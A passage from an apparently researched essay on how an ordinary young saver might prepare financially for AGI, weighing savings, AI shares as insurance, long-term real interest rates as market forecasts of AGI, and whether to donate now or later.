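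Pensioners are an imperfect precedent because they vote in large numbers, they paid in while they worked, and today's workers support them partly because they expect to be old themselves. Payments to people who have never been able to work are better evidence for Trammell and Ho's argument, though these payments are often small. After AGI, the people needing support would be a majority of voters, which would help them as long as elections decide who governs.

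Taxing capital could still be difficult, because capital can move. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal holdings in two countries, the first of which raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and puts only her new investment in the second country, she needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the first. At a return of 100%, she needs a year at most. A country without much capital of its own would be even worse off, and its citizens might have to rely on foreigners.

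Trammell and Ho compare ways of making support harder to withdraw. Under a UBI, people receive money but own nothing that produces it. With a sovereign wealth fund like Norway's, the state owns shares on their behalf. "Universal basic capital" would give each person their own shares, possibly with limits on selling them to prevent a repeat of what happened in Russia. Private savings are a small version of this that people can build themselves. They keep paying if a government cancels its UBI, provided that it still protects shareholders.

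### When a modest sum would change a person's life

The table applies these possibilities to the $20,000 that the 22-year-old could save in two years.

| What happens | What $20,000 would do for her |
|---|---|
| She loses her job years before growth or public support makes up for it | Cover about eight months at $30,000 a year |
| Wages disappear, the state pays little, and small investors share in hundredfold growth | Become $2 million, enough to live on |
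| Wages disappear and everyone receives a generous income | Add some comfort and status |
| AI, or a small group controlling it, takes over existing property | Nothing |
| People go on earning good wages | Help as much as savings do today |

Her savings would make the greatest difference in the second case, but that case requires the unusual combination of a government that lets people go hungry and courts that still protect brokerage accounts. Many states have defended property better than they have fed the poor, but hungry people may revolt and seize what others own. The first case requires only a gap between when her employer stops paying her and when somebody else starts, and $20,000 would help her through it even if her investments had not grown.

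## How much to save, what to hold and when to give

A case for some savings leaves open how much of her pay the 22-year-old should keep saving. Writers who expect AGI soon disagree even about whether she should save more or less than usual.

### How much to save

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a LessWrong post from 2026, starts by advising readers to take the family trip to Italy now. Its author thinks AGI will probably arrive within a decade and turn out either very well or very badly. If it goes well, people will be so much richer that the cost of the trip will matter little. If it goes badly, they may be dead. The author therefore thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050, but advises against maxing out credit cards.

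One commenter wanted the list to include accumulating capital before human work loses its value. The author replied that most readers don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, but endorsed an emergency fund. The commenter answered that even smaller savings would support a person for longer, and would matter most outside America, in countries with no big AI companies to tax.

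Another commenter pointed out that $1,000 saved today might become $1 million by 2040. The author considers such returns possible but too unlikely to plan around, and thinks investing the $7,500 that a trip might cost would not measurably change anyone's share of the resources beyond the solar system. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone who needs the $7,500 for rent. The author also narrowed the original claim to young people saving for retirement in a world much like today's.

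Benjamin Todd reaches the opposite conclusion by considering the years when wages might collapse. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) treats large savings as critical for getting through that collapse, and he repeated the advice to save more in the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI*. He also suggests becoming a citizen of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally, because its government would have more to share out. He chose steps that would be useful even if AGI is a long way off, as savings clearly would be.

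An EA Forum user has proposed a compromise in which people estimate the chance that AGI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved for retirement. If the 22-year-old had planned to save $10,000 a year and thinks there is a 60% chance of no AGI before she retires, she would save $6,000 a year.

This rule's weak point is that it gives savings no value in any future with AGI. A better version would average two plans, one for each future. In the table, she always saves $10,000 a year if she knows AGI isn't coming, and the chance of no AGI stays at 60%.

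| What she would save each year if she knew AGI was coming | What she should save now |
|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 |
| $5,000 | $8,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $14,000 |

A 10% overall chance of a bad AGI outcome can be enough to cancel the case for saving less. Suppose that savings hardly matter in three quarters of AGI outcomes, because she is either dead or well provided for, but that in the other quarter wages disappear, the state pays little, and she wishes she had saved $40,000 a year. The average over all AGI outcomes is then $10,000 a year, which is too much to justify saving less. Averaging is a rough method, because running out of money hurts more than having some left over, and this too favours saving more.

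The rule's author accepts much of this. Some AGI outcomes might come without a UBI, and the author's first calculations suggested saving somewhat more than the rule gives. The author also says people should save more if AI may soon automate their jobs or if their employers match their contributions. For people whose jobs are at risk, being able to change jobs quickly may help even more than money. If an employer matches every dollar she puts in, her money doubles at once. However, retirement accounts often charge a penalty for early withdrawals, so they are a poor place for money she might need at 26.

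### What to hold

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander prefers shares to bonds, because a bond pays a fixed sum however fast the economy grows. A saver who put $20,000 into an American government bond paying 2.95% a year above inflation would have about $26,700 in today's money after ten years. If the economy grew a hundredfold in that time and shares kept pace, $20,000 invested in shares would grow to $2 million.

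Alexander isn't convinced that AI shares are better than other shares. IBM's shareholders didn't get rich from the computing revolution, nor did Yahoo's from the internet. He thinks the chip designer Nvidia could do well early on, but its business is intellectual work, which a superintelligent AI could replace, so an investor would have to switch into physical capital at the right moment. He thinks this is far riskier than buying index funds, since the possible gains are so large that it would be silly to miss them by trying too hard to pick winners.

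He also expects land on Earth and authentic old art to become more valuable, because nobody can make more of them. Higher land prices may not help the owner of an ordinary house, for the reasons Trammell and Patel give. He is wary of cryptocurrencies because a superintelligent AI could invent better ones.

Another argument for holding AI shares is that they insure against losing wages to AI. The more work AI takes over, the more these companies should earn, so their shares would rise as workers lost income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this. In its main example, a leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household can consume 25% less. If people think there is a 1% chance of this each year, they will pay roughly twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI companies as for a dollar from other companies. The insurance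 is only partial, because much of the gain goes to private firms. The risk of extinction also makes it less valuable, because nobody would be alive to collect. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper. He warns that one of its other results is wrong as stated.

Insurance usually costs money, and AI shares could be worth buying as insurance even if they were a bad investment on average. Suppose, for example, there is a 20% chance that AI takes the 22-year-old's job. If it does, AI shares triple and an index fund rises by half. If it doesn't, AI shares halve and the index fund rises by 10%.

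| What $20,000 becomes | AI shares | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes her job (20% chance) | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| She keeps her job (80% chance) | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Average | $20,000 | $23,600 |

She gives up $3,600 on average to have an extra $30,000 when she has no wage. That could be a reasonable price for a translator whose work AI is already taking over, but it would be a bad deal for an engineer at an AI start-up, who could lose both her job and her savings if the AI boom collapsed. The insurance would also fail if AI took the translator's job during a general market crash, so she would still need some cash. Anyone who owns a fund that holds the whole market already has some of this insurance, because the fund includes the listed AI companies.

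Many people buy AI shares not just as insurance but because they think the market has underestimated AGI and they will profit when share prices rise to reflect it. Economists who doubt this cite the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that asset prices already reflect available information, so investors can't expect to beat the market by using it. Large investors have heard the case for AGI. If they believe it, the price of AI shares already includes it, and the 22-year-old would be paying in full for the growth she expects. Even so, she could reasonably buy the shares as insurance, which can be worth having at a fair price.

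### Whether markets expect AGI

High AI share prices don't show whether investors expect AGI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in *Pricing Transformative AI* that AI companies could make large profits by replacing workers slightly more cheaply, without much effect on economic growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking instead at long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). They made the argument on the EA Forum and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

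Their reasoning starts from why people save. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to put money aside today. If they expect to be dead, they have less reason still. In both cases savings become scarce, and borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract them. In a simple form,

r = ρ + δ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, σ is how fast extra money loses value as people get richer, and g is economic growth. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% with no extinction risk gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 10% gives 11%. Growth of 2% with a 10% yearly risk of extinction gives 13%. So the test can pick up an expectation of AGI whether investors think it will go well or badly, but it can't tell the two apart.

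When Chow and colleagues wrote, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was only 1.6%. In their fuller model, which allows for uncertainty about when AGI arrives, a 50% chance of AGI within five years would add 13 percentage points to that rate, a 50% chance within ten years would add 6.5, and a 20% chance by 2043 would add only 1.1. They concluded that markets were giving very little weight to AGI within ten years.

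The 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.4 points since the end of 2022. In August 2026 the American government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reports a ten-year real yield of 2.95% in early December. Even if AI caused the whole rise in the 30-year yield, that would fit a chance of little more than 20% that AGI arrives by 2043. Investors who shared Lifland and colleagues' forecast would have pushed rates far higher.

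AI probably isn't responsible for all of the rise in bond yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits. Long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. He argues that yields should have fallen too if AI spending had been holding them up. One week of trading is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the whole rise as a forecast of AGI.

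Researchers can reduce the problem by looking at the days around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), a later version of their 2025 paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly when forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner after the release. Andrews and Farboodi find the same pattern when they drop any one, two or three releases and when they control for other economic news.

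If good news about AI makes people expect faster growth, the formula predicts the opposite. In the simplest model, each release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or consider extreme outcomes less likely. Alternatively, good news about AI might enrich people who own shares while the households that buy safe bonds expect to have less. Rich people who gain from AI might also save most of their gains and buy more bonds. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung and two other economists suggest that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, finds that yields rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

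Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. If it's the one about unequal gains, interest rates could be low even though people expect AGI, because worried workers are saving for a future without wages. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) shows that more reason to save may not keep rates low. Maresca assumes that people's wealth when AGI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. This gives them an extra reason to save, yet interest rates rise to 10–16% in his main scenarios, because capital brings a claim on future AI labour as well as its normal return, and people will lend only at a much higher rate if they have to give up that claim. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) adds the objection that the effect depends on what kind of growth AI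 brings. More of the goods people already have would make an extra dollar less useful to them, but a new treatment that added decades of healthy life might make them want to save for it.

Other critics think investors haven't worked out what AGI would mean for markets. In a comment on Chow and colleagues' post, one reader argued that prices only reflect what traders think, and that hardly any traders had estimated the probability of AGI. Another noted that the trading firm Jane Street has staff who read LessWrong but doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. Defenders of the market replied that anyone who found such a large mistake could make a fortune from it. Commenters also argued about early 2020, when some of them were stocking up for the pandemic weeks before shares crashed on 20 February. Andrews and Farboodi's results make it harder to believe that investors ignore AI altogether,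 but investors could still badly misjudge how fast it will change the economy.

People who think the market is wrong can bet against long-term government bonds, as Chow and colleagues suggest, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise. A bond fund whose price falls by about 20% for each percentage-point rise in rates would lose roughly 60% if rates rose by three points. Someone who made this bet at the end of 2022 was right that rates would rise, though quite possibly for reasons unrelated to AGI. The bet can also lose money for years before it pays off, and it never pays off if AI kills everyone before prices adjust.

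Higher interest rates could also make share prices fall while dividends rise. A share's price depends on how much investors value its future dividends today. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, and we ignore the extra return that investors want for taking risks,

price = next year's dividend / (r − g)

Andrews and Farboodi set σ at 2. With ρ at 1%, growth of 2% then gives an interest rate of 5%, and a share that pays $3 next year is worth $100. If AGI doubles the dividend to $6 and raises growth to 10%, the interest rate becomes 21% and the share is worth only about $55. An owner who lives on her dividends has twice the income, but one who has lost her job and must sell shares to pay the rent gets little more than half what she would have got before. With σ at 1, the price would double along with the dividend, so a fall is possible but far from certain.

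Todd also suggests long-term debt at a fixed rate, since a borrower can invest the money and keep the difference if returns rise far above the interest rate. But her wages could stop before returns rise. A $200,000 mortgage at 6% over 30 years costs about $14,400 a year, so her $20,000 would cover the payments for less than a year and a half, even if she spent it on nothing else.

### When to give

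People in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can, have a similar debate about when to donate. Philip Trammell argues for waiting in his work on "patient philanthropy". As Chow and colleagues summarise it, donors who care about future people as much as people today should be willing to invest for a long time, because interest will let them do more good later. At 2.95% a year above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $23,900 in 30 years. Donors may also know more by then about which projects work. If AI labour becomes cheap, a grant that pays for one researcher today might later pay for thousands of AI researchers.

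Waiting is much less attractive to donors who think they may lose the chance to give. If there is a 5% chance each year that humanity dies out or money stops mattering, donors have about a 21% chance of still being able to use the $23,900 after 30 years, so its expected value is $5,100. With these returns, giving now has a higher expected value than waiting if the yearly risk is above roughly 2.9%.

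AGI could also bring far higher investment returns, which is a reason for a donor who expects it soon to wait. Suppose her investments grow a hundredfold and there is a 50% chance that she can still use the money. Each dollar she keeps would be worth $50 on average, so waiting is better if a dollar then does more than 2% as much good as it would today. It surely would if some people were still starving. But if the world had become rich enough to end poverty, even a huge donation might achieve very little.

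Some opportunities to give will disappear, whatever returns a donor could earn by waiting. A donor can't pay for research on making the first AGI safe after somebody has built it, and thousands of cheap AI researchers would arrive too late to help. Early work can also influence later work, because a researcher funded in 2027 may train others, and lawmakers may copy the first good law on AI. L Rudolf L's fear that ordinary people will lose their influence is another reason to act early. But the case for giving now doesn't apply to every cause. One commenter on the retirement rule pointed out that campaigns to get companies to promise changes by some distant year may have no effect if AGI arrives first.

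Chow and colleagues go further and suggest that donors who expect AGI soon could borrow to give. In their example, a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year, and she can borrow at no interest. If she borrows $10, she expects to repay $5. Borrowing makes sense for her even if other investors never share her view. But they assume that she will have the same income next year if she survives. If AGI ended paid work without killing anyone, she would still owe the $10 and have no wage to repay it.

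The choice is especially difficult for AI company employees who own a lot of their employer's shares. These shares are likely to rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when there is least time to give the money away. If many colleagues become rich together, they may all want to fund the same few organisations, and those who give early may find better opportunities. An employee can sell and give some shares each year and keep the rest, so she doesn't have to be right about when AGI will arrive.

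The source for the retirement rule recommends donating much of the money people no longer save, while donations can still make a difference. It puts this ahead of spending on things like the Italy trip, which would become cheaper if AGI went well. For the 22-year-old, this would mean donating much of the $4,000 a year that the rule frees. She can wait to give more until she knows whether her job is safe, but she can't get back what she has already donated.
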